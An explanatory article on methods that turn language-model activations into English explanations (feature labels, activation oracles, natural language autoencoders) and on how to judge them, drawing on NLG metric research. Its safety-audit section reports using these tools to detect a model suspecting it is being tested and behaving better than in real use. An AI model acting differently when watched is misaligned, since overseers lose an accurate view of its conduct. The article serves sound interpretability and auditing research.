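# Evaluating free-text explanations of model internals: lessons from natural language generation

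## What these explanations are and how they are made

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it represents everything in between as numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the model computes with them. It usually produces vectors, diagrams and lists of example passages, which a specialist then has to interpret. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a second language model to do this interpretation and write an explanation in ordinary English, such as "this part of the network responds to film titles" or "the model expects the next line to end in 'rabbit'". These explanations are easy to read, and some can be produced by the million. But they are hard to check, because nobody has an independent interpretation of the numbers to compare them with.

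### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called an *activation*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this list as a shared channel, because each layer takes the list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The activation at a given layer is therefore the token's starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. Some of those additions come from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest come from blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately.

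Suppose a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet and supplies the opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The line break is itself a token, and the list of numbers that Opus 4.6 computes at that token, two-thirds of the way through its layers, is one activation. By then attention could have brought in information from every earlier word, so the activation can contain much more than the fact that a line has ended.

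A *neuron* is one of the simple computing elements inside an MLP, and it outputs one number per token. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example of a neuron in OpenAI's GPT-2 with the label "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Most neurons do not stand for a single topic like this, so interpreting a model is not as simple as compiling a dictionary of its neurons. Neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, which researchers call polysemanticity.

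The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. It is a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zeros, and then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a *feature*. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) examined SAEs, some with 131,000 features, in which fewer than 60 features were non-zero at a time. The hope is that, with so few features non-zero at once, each will stand for one thing.

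The best-known example is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, one of millions that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The feature corresponds to a particular combination of neurons. According to Anthropic, it is active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and the features also respond to images. When researchers increased its strength, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge, as Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits the strongest activations but gives false confidence that it fits the others.

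A neuron and an SAE feature both yield one number per token, and the word *unit* covers either.

### Labels for single units

A *unit label* is a short text about what a unit responds to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to write these labels automatically. They showed GPT-4 passages of text and a GPT-2 neuron's activation at each token, then asked it to describe the pattern briefly. To grade the label, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone and compared the predictions with the true values. The OpenAI team published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

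The labelling model looks for what a set of passages has in common. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts unit labels, shows one model's reasoning about a unit active in the middle of "To Kill a Mockingbird", "The Good, the Bad and the Ugly" and "How I Met Your Mother". The model inferred that the unit picks out the beginnings of titles of famous works. For another unit, active on about one token in three thousand, Neuronpedia lists two machine-written labels, "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics". Both are sensible, but they lead to slightly different predictions about a sentence on, say, artificial neurons, and a reader can't choose between them from the wording alone.

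SAEs raised the number of units that need labels from hundreds of thousands to millions, and Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline to label units at that scale.

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the target model (the model whose internals are to be explained) and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the activating tokens and list their strengths after each passage.
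3. Give the passages to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and ask for a short interpretation.

One feature was active in passages containing "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

Several choices made before the labelling model runs affect the label it writes. A window of 32 tokens is too short to show a pattern that spans a page. The sample of text also matters. In the largest SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. The choice of passages affects how broad the label is. When Paulo and colleagues used only a feature's strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but did not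 fit its weaker activations, which is similar to the complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When they sampled evenly from weak to strong, some labels were too broad to be informative.

A label of this kind also describes only the text that activates a unit. Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the target model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

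### Answers to questions about an activation

A unit label summarises one unit over many texts, but an auditor more often wants to know everything the target model represents at one point in one text. Combining the labels of the active features gives a list of topics drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Since 2024, researchers have tried to improve on this by giving a language model the activation itself as input.

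Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, did this without any training. They ran a model on an ordinary text and saved the activation at one token, such as "CEO". Then they ran the model on a second prompt that set up a pattern of repetition, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At the question mark, they replaced the model's activation with the saved one and let the model continue. If the saved activation encodes "CEO", the model should continue the pattern by writing "CEO". Other prompts can draw out different information. With "Tell me facts about X" and the saved activation in place of X, the model describes the entity the activation represents. When they used a description prompt on activations from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

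The method has an ambiguity that recurs in all the methods that followed it. The layers above the point of insertion keep computing, and they can add information that the activation didn't contain. If the second prompt is "The capital of X is" and the model answers "Paris", the activation may have contained Paris or only France. Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only to show what later computation can decode from an activation, and they say that the activation need not store all of it.

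The model in Patchscopes is also not trained to read transplanted activations, and Barez and colleagues note that inserting them can put the model into unfamiliar states, which makes the decoding worse. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model for this task. Each training example pairs an activation with a question and its answer. To make an example, they give the target model an instruction, such as to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, and save an activation. The question might ask how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer might be that it highlights a sense of self-assured victory. A separate language model writes the instruction, the question and the answer. Training on many such examples produces a *verbalizer*, a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about what the activation contains.

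Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training so that one verbalizer could take almost any question. A prompt to an activation oracle names the layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder token per activation, then the question:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

At the oracle's own layer 1, each saved activation goes in on top of what is already there. If h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the saved one, the new value is

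h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. The formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of h before adding it. This lets the oracle accept activations from any layer without adjustment, at the price of throwing away how large the original was.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples from three sources. The first was the LatentQA data, which contains questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as to talk like a pirate. The second was a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle had to predict the words just before or just after the point where the activation came from, a task that can use any text because it needs no human labelling. In all three, the correct answer comes from the text around the activation, because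 nobody has correct answers about the activation itself. An oracle therefore has to generalise from its training to report anything beyond the text.

In the demonstration case, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to play the word game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never states it. The researchers save the model's activations on a prompt that does not contain the word, insert them into the oracle's prompt and ask what the secret word is. The oracle sometimes names it. A correct answer is impressive because the oracle could not have got it from the prompt alone.

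Some Anthropic researchers worked on the method, and the company's own account raises a concern similar to the Paris example. A target model may represent several clues about a user without combining them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle with access to the same clues might make that inference itself and report it as the target model's belief.

### Open-ended descriptions

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs neither a question nor a known correct answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.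 If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried information about the activation.

The verbalizer is prompted for four or five text snippets describing a vector, and the rescaled activation takes the place of a word in the prompt. The reconstructor is the same kind of model, cut off at the layer under study. It processes the description, and a learned transformation then turns its last activation into the guess.

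Plain copies of the target model cannot do this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, saved the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage by describing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean court history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing, that the style is formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

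Opus 4.5 saw the passages but not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might be processing. The verbalizer is first trained on these guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through all later training.

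After the warm start the summaries drop out and reinforcement learning takes over, a form of training in which outputs that earn a higher reward become more likely. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, the reconstructor rebuilds the activations, and both models then adjust so as to shrink the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The verbalizer's reward increases as this error decreases. A further penalty discourages its writing from drifting too far.

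A raw loss means little without a yardstick, so the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a lazy reconstructor that ignores the description and offers the average every time. If that lazy error is 0.50 and the real one is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Zero is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Learning to imitate summaries of the text thus gets an NLA about halfway to its final score.

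The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, because the two models had converged on a code that worked between them. With the warm start, the descriptions stay legible. For the carrot couplet, the NLA's description at the line break mentions rabbits repeatedly before Opus 4.6 has written any of the second line, which ends in "a starving rabbit". The same description quotes phrases that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". Claims like these, which the available evidence contradicts or fails to support, are called *confabulations*.

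### The comparison with natural language generation

Natural language generation (NLG) is the study of systems that write text, such as forecasts from weather data, summaries of articles, and captions for images. A verbalizer is an NLG system with an unusual input. NLG researchers spent about two decades studying how to judge the quality of machine-written text, and much of what they learned was discouraging. Automatic metrics, which typically score a text by its overlap with one that a person wrote, tracked human judgment weakly. Human evaluations were inconsistent, with studies asking raters different questions under the same name. Papers also often omitted details needed to check or repeat the evaluation.

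Explanations of activations are harder to check than weather reports. An editor can compare a weather report with the table of temperatures behind it, but nobody can compare an explanation with the several thousand unlabelled numbers it describes, so every check has to be indirect.

Many of those checks, in both fields, compute a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two series rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose a feature's true activations on the five words "they were forced to retreat" are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 8, and a model given only the words and the feature's label predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.97, even though the model predicted no activation on "forced". Halving the prediction for "retreat" to 5 leaves the correlation unchanged,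 because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Moving that prediction to "were" lowers the correlation to −0.32. The *simulation score* that Bills and colleagues gave each unit label is a correlation of this kind. In NLG the two series are usually a metric's scores for a set of texts and people's ratings of the same texts.

### Use in safety audits

Anthropic has used these explanations to examine new models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's testing, lists activation oracles and SAE features among the tools staff tried in the alignment assessment. Anthropic also used NLAs in the pre-deployment audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

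Researchers used NLA descriptions to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the switch, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later confirmed this when they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

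NLA descriptions are also used to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, since a model that does may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions pointed to this suspicion in transcripts where the model never expressed it. These descriptions can't be checked against a training file, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model's actual belief is unobservable. They instead made the test scenarios more or less realistic, or altered the model's activations directly, and checked whether the NLA descriptions changed in the expected direction.

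## Plausible, faithful and useful explanations

An explanation of an activation is *plausible* if it seems sensible to a reader, given what that reader can see. It is *faithful* if it is true of what the target model represents or computes. It is *useful* if it lets someone predict or find something they otherwise would not. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, but readers can easily assume that a fluent, sensible description is also true and worth acting on.

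*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers did not say which they were evaluating. They drew on *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), which separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which are less accurate in order to suit the user. Both papers are mainly about explaining a model's decisions, such as why it called a review positive. For explanations of activations, faithfulness also has to cover claims about what the model represents at one point in a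 text, whether or not the model acts on that information.

### How the three come apart

Suppose a company's language model answers customer emails, and an auditor wants to know when the model will refuse a refund. A customer writes, "I have asked three times and nobody has replied." The auditor gets a description of the model's activation at the last word of this email.

Suppose the description is "the customer is frustrated", but the activation contains only the information that the message is in English and has ended. The description is plausible, because anyone who reads the email would agree with it. But it misdescribes the activation, and the auditor still can't predict refunds.

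Now suppose the description is "unit 4,102 in the layer below is above its average value", and this is true. The description is faithful, but if nobody knows what unit 4,102 responds to, it is neither plausible nor useful, because the auditor cannot tell whether it is sensible or do anything with it.

Finally, suppose the verbalizer writes about lemon cake whenever the model is about to refuse and about apple pie whenever it is about to pay. The activation has nothing to do with baking, and the text makes no sense to someone reading the email, but an auditor who notices the pattern can use it to predict every refusal.

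Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. The system highlights random content words in the input when a model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, although the highlighted text had no special role in the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an improvement in users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

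In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems slightly too strong, since the auditor can act on the lemon cakes for as long as the pattern lasts. But the auditor doesn't know why it lasts, so can't tell whether it will survive the next model update. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a faithful explanation may be too technical for the people who need it.

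How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, the technical terms in a medical explanation convince a layperson, but a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. No reader has comparable expertise for judging descriptions of activations.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. For example, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is more faithful to the strong activations of the feature it describes than to the weak ones.

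A sentence can also be only partly faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description in which a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, while the second is a claim about what the state does. A reader would probably accept both, but the second could be false even if the first is true.

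Researchers can test a claim about what an internal state does by changing the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment as their standard. In it, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first works out "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

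### The argument from reasonableness

Such experiments take work, and it is much easier to read some explanations and report that they are reasonable. A paper that offers this as evidence about the model relies on an argument of the following form:

1. The explanation makes sense given the input.
2. Explanations that make sense given the input are usually true of the model.
3. So this explanation is probably true of the model.

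Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come close to the first step when they write that NLA explanations are "plausible given the context of an activation". But in the same sentence they also cite support from SAE features and success in audits, and they check each case study by a separate method, so their argument does not depend on plausibility alone.

The second premise is the weak point because it depends on how often false explanations also make sense. Suppose half of a verbalizer's descriptions are true of the model, and readers find 95% of the true ones sensible. If they find only 20% of the false ones sensible, a sensible description has an 83% chance of being true (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). If they find 90% of the false ones sensible, the chance is 51%, barely above the 50% chance before anyone read it.

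There is good reason to fear that the second case is the realistic one. A writer who sees the input but not the activation can still describe what the model is probably representing. If that description is as sensible as the verbalizer's, then the sensibleness of a description doesn't show that it draws on the activation. Claude Opus 4.5 was in this position when it wrote the warm-start summaries for NLA training. In its summary of the passage on Korean court history, Claude noted that the section headings were quotations, so the coming account of a cabinet meeting would probably include direct speech. This reads like a finding about the target model's expectations, even though Claude would have written the same thing if the target model had expected nothing of the kind. Earlier verbalizers face a similar problem. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization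 Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a model given only the input text did about as well as those verbalizers on some of the tests used to evaluate them.

Claude's guess may be correct. A model trained to predict text probably represents what a careful reader would notice, so the second premise may well hold for claims about topic or genre. But then the auditor learns little from the explanation that they couldn't learn from the input. Auditors mostly want to know when the model represents something a sensible reader would not expect, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and in those cases the most plausible description is likely to be wrong.

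When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, for example, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible cue, such as the word "vodka". A grader who judged descriptions by whether they made sense given the input would have marked these down, even though they led researchers to the faulty training data.

Training a model on explanations that people find reasonable can make its own explanations less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, consider a two-part classifier. A selector highlights some words of a film review, and a predictor, which receives only those words, decides whether the review is positive. In their fictional example, the review is "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector, which has learned to imitate highlights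 chosen by people, chooses "negative" because of the word "Iran". It highlights "disappointed" instead because people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The highlight looks sensible but hides the fact that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict.

Another way to test the second premise is to apply an interpretability method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent responses using the standard analysis of the time. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model, could still predict the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy. The paper also cites work that found apparently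 interpretable SAE features in randomly initialized models. Random weights still pass on information about the input, so a label could correctly describe the text that activates a unit in such a network but would be wrong as an account of anything the network had learned to compute.

The second premise has a possible defence in the philosophy of science. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on mechanistic interpretability, argues that explanations with virtues such as simplicity are more likely to be true. But the paper also requires a valid explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a causal mechanism, and a description that merely sounds right may meet neither requirement.

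### What plausibility is still good for

A description that gets the input wrong deserves some distrust. Anyone can see, for instance, that the carrot prompt contains no white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that such errors cast doubt on the description's claims about the model, which are harder to check. Failing this test is therefore more informative than passing it. The test should cover only claims about what the text contains, because a model may represent the user as Russian even when the prompt doesn't mention Russia.

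Readability matters too, because a true explanation that nobody can understand is of little use to an auditor. Jacovi and Goldberg call one version of this problem a Trojan explanation, which carries real information in a form the reader would not think to look for. In the two-part classifier, the highlighted words are faithful in the sense that the predictor received nothing else. But the selector could encode its own classification in the pattern of the highlights, for instance by highlighting commas for one class and full stops for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for this by training a separate model to predict a classifier's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one classifier of film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the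 design prevented it from doing so.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against requiring explanations to be plausible as well as faithful. In their view, someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. That person needs a comprehensible explanation, and can then judge whether the model's reasons were sensible. This seems correct for an auditor, to whom a clear description of a bizarre representation is more useful than a reassuring description.

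### Where the comparison with NLG breaks

*Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019) was an early attempt to connect explainable AI with the evaluation of generated text. Reiter writes that every text in natural language generation (NLG) has a communicative goal, and that researchers evaluate the text by how well it achieves that goal as well as by its accuracy and fluency. His example is a report for an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The report concludes that water is unlikely to be very close to the well. A small amount of water there would not make the report wrong, because it would not change the company's decision.

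Reiter lists three purposes that an explanation of an AI system may serve: helping developers debug the system, helping users detect mistakes in its reasoning, and building trust in its recommendations. A developer who debugs with a false explanation will probably find out, because the fix won't work. But a plausible explanation can raise trust whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

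Of the purposes an explanation can serve, detecting mistakes is the closest to safety auditing. In Reiter's example of that purpose, a doctor can check a medical AI's explanation against independent information, because the doctor can look at the patient while the AI has only the patient's record. An auditor reading a description of an activation usually has only the transcript to check it against.

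The same difficulty affects accuracy. Reiter compares two explanations of a statistical model's estimate that a man called John has a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. One lists the inputs, including his age, his education and his 50 years of smoking a pack a day. The other is a short narrative, in which John may develop cancer because of his smoking "even though he does not have a family history of lung cancer". Reiter thinks the narrative is probably better for most people but less accurate, since the model doesn't sort its inputs into good and bad. He can judge this because he knows the model's inputs and how such models work. Nobody has an equivalent list for an activation, so we can't tell how much a readable description distorts it.

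Reiter also observes that the most popular way to evaluate NLG systems is to ask people to rate the texts. He asks whether ratings can reliably measure things like trust, and whether someone should check the explanations for accuracy first. Checking a weather report or a summary is laborious but possible. Herman points out that success in machine translation means matching human performance, so a bias towards human preferences does less harm there than in interpretability, where matching humans is not the goal. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead.

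This changes what a disagreement between a metric and human raters means. In NLG the raters are usually the standard, so a metric that tracks them weakly is a bad metric. With explanations of activations, either the metric or the raters might be wrong, and a metric that tracks the raters closely may only be measuring how sensible the text sounds. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) illustrate this limitation in *Rubrik's Cube*, a recent rubric for grading explanations. It covers eight qualities, including grammar, conciseness and plausibility. They left out fidelity because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted a general-purpose rubric. That is reasonable for their material, written justifications for answers to multiple-choice questions. But if the rubric were applied to descriptions of activations, Claude's guesses about the Korean passage could get full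 marks.

Human raters can still judge whether a description is readable, and they can check its claims about the input much as they would check a summary against an article. To check its claims about the model itself, they need evidence from outside the text, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

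## Automatic scores and human judgment

Asking people to rate machine-written text is slow and expensive, so NLG researchers have long relied on automatic metrics. The two best known are BLEU (2002), designed for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), designed for summaries. Both give machine-written text a higher score the more words it shares with a *reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same input.

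### Counting shared words

Suppose the reference for a weather forecast is "heavy rain will arrive by evening", and a system writes "heavy rain will leave by evening". BLEU counts how many of the system's words also occur in the reference, here five out of six. It then does the same for runs of two, three and four words and combines the four fractions:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the fraction of the system's n-word runs that occur in the reference, and B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the system's text is shorter than the reference. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in the reference, so a system can't do well by writing "rain rain rain". ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, is the fraction of the reference's words that the system's text contains. It suits summaries because it shows how much the summary left out.

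The forecast is wrong, but its BLEU score is √(5/6 · 3/5), or 0.71, if we count only single words and word pairs. Its ROUGE-1 score is 5/6, or 0.83. "Expect a downpour tonight" is right, but it scores zero on both metrics because it shares no words with the reference. Word overlap is a reasonable substitute for human judgment only if such cases are rare, and researchers usually check this by correlating the scores with people's ratings.

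Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) compared 21 automatic metrics with human ratings in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*. They collected 2,460 texts from three systems that turn lists of facts about restaurants and hotels into sentences. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 6 on whether it gave all the useful information, whether a native speaker could have produced it, and its overall quality. The researchers took the median of the three ratings and computed its Spearman correlation with each metric. A Spearman correlation compares how two measures rank items and ignores the sizes of the gaps between them.

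No metric reached a moderate correlation. The highest positive correlation was 0.33, for one system on one dataset, and it came from a metric that simply counted words per sentence. The best result for word overlap was 0.30. For another system, the best word-based metric reached only 0.09 on informativeness, which random scores matched at least once in the study. The metrics also did poorly at choosing between two texts written from the same facts. Depending on the metric and dataset, they agreed with people on which text was better, or that the two were equal, 31% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

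One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". Crowdworkers gave the system's sentence a median rating of 6, but the word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4. However, the crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately, and no metric can closely track noisy ratings.

The metrics did better on bad texts. Among texts that people rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, the word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, compared with barely 0.2 among the rest. This makes sense because a garbled text such as "i but i but i but" will match no reference, while a good text may or may not use the reference's words. But people rated 79% of the texts as good on informativeness, so the metrics couldn't tell most of the texts apart.

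Metrics also did better at comparing whole systems, since errors on single texts partly cancel out in an average. On each of the three datasets, the system with more word overlap also had the higher average rating for informativeness. With only three comparisons of two systems each, chance alone would produce such a match one time in eight. Novikova and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Reiter and Belz, who in 2009 found a correlation of 0.96 between a metric similar to BLEU and people's ratings of weather forecasts.

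These systems were far weaker than today's language models, and newer metrics have since appeared. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers had validated these newer metrics and found the same problem in all of them. Metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning, so they could give credit for "downpour", but they may also treat a sentence and its negation as similar. Language models used as judges tend to agree with people better than the older metrics do, though the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely.

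Findings conflict even for a single metric. According to Oliva and colleagues, one team found ROUGE-1 the weakest version of ROUGE on news summaries, and another found it the best on a different dataset. Metrics have also agreed less with human judgment as systems have improved. When Goyal, Li and Durrett compared summaries in 2022, people preferred those written by GPT-3, but reference-based metrics tended to rank them below the others.

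### How unit labels are scored

One clear advantage of scores for unit labels over BLEU is that they don't need a reference. Researchers give the label to a language model, called the *scorer*, which predicts something about the unit's behaviour. They then compare the prediction with the unit's recorded behaviour. Unusual wording doesn't lower the score as long as the scorer can interpret it.

*Simulation* is the method that Bills and colleagues introduced. If aₜ is the true activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the simulation score is the correlation

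r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)² )

where each sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a unit responds to words about going back, and the test sentence is "She will return to base tonight".

| Token | She | will | return | to | base | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 1.67. The top of the fraction is 63.3, and the two sums under the root are 51.3 and 83.3. The score is therefore 63.3/65.4, or about 0.97, even though the scorer missed the activation on "base". A label that fits only a unit's strongest activations, like "Golden Gate Bridge", can therefore get a nearly perfect score. False alarms on this sentence would lower the score more. If the label were "verbs" and the scorer predicted 10 for both "will" and "return", the score would drop to 0.56.

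A false alarm can lower the score only if the test contains a passage that causes one. EleutherAI, whose labelling pipeline Paulo and colleagues describe, gave an example in 2024. A unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. Simulation tests usually consist of passages that activate the unit strongly, sometimes mixed with random ones. The label works on the activating passages, and few random passages will contain a phrase like "bus stop", where it would fail, so it gets a high score.

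Bills and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the target model ran and measured how much the model's output changed. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues found the correlation between simulated and real activations a reasonable substitute for this compute-intensive test, and mostly used the correlation.

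Simulation is expensive too, because the scorer has to consider every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 labels costs at least $3,600 by simulation with Llama 70B, but only about $600 to $700 by either of two simpler methods, detection and fuzzing. They argue that these methods also fit SAE features better. A feature is inactive in nearly all text, so its label should mainly separate the text that activates the feature from the text that doesn't.

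In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the unit, without having to identify the word responsible. Given the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should accept a passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, spread evenly from weak to strong, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing gives a score of about 50%.

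In *fuzzing*, markers surround some tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Markers around "tight end" would be correct, but markers around "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches would not.

The same label can score well on one method and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Such verbs appear in almost every passage, so the label doesn't help a scorer pick out the passages that activate the feature, but a scorer can match the word "is" to the label when it is marked. Another feature responds to parts of web addresses. Its label scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise a marked address, but 0.19 on simulation, because it couldn't predict which parts of the address would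 activate the feature. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method, which is only one of the choices involved. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to decisions about the pipeline. The scorer also may not need the label at all, since *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule that ignores the label can beat language-model scorers.

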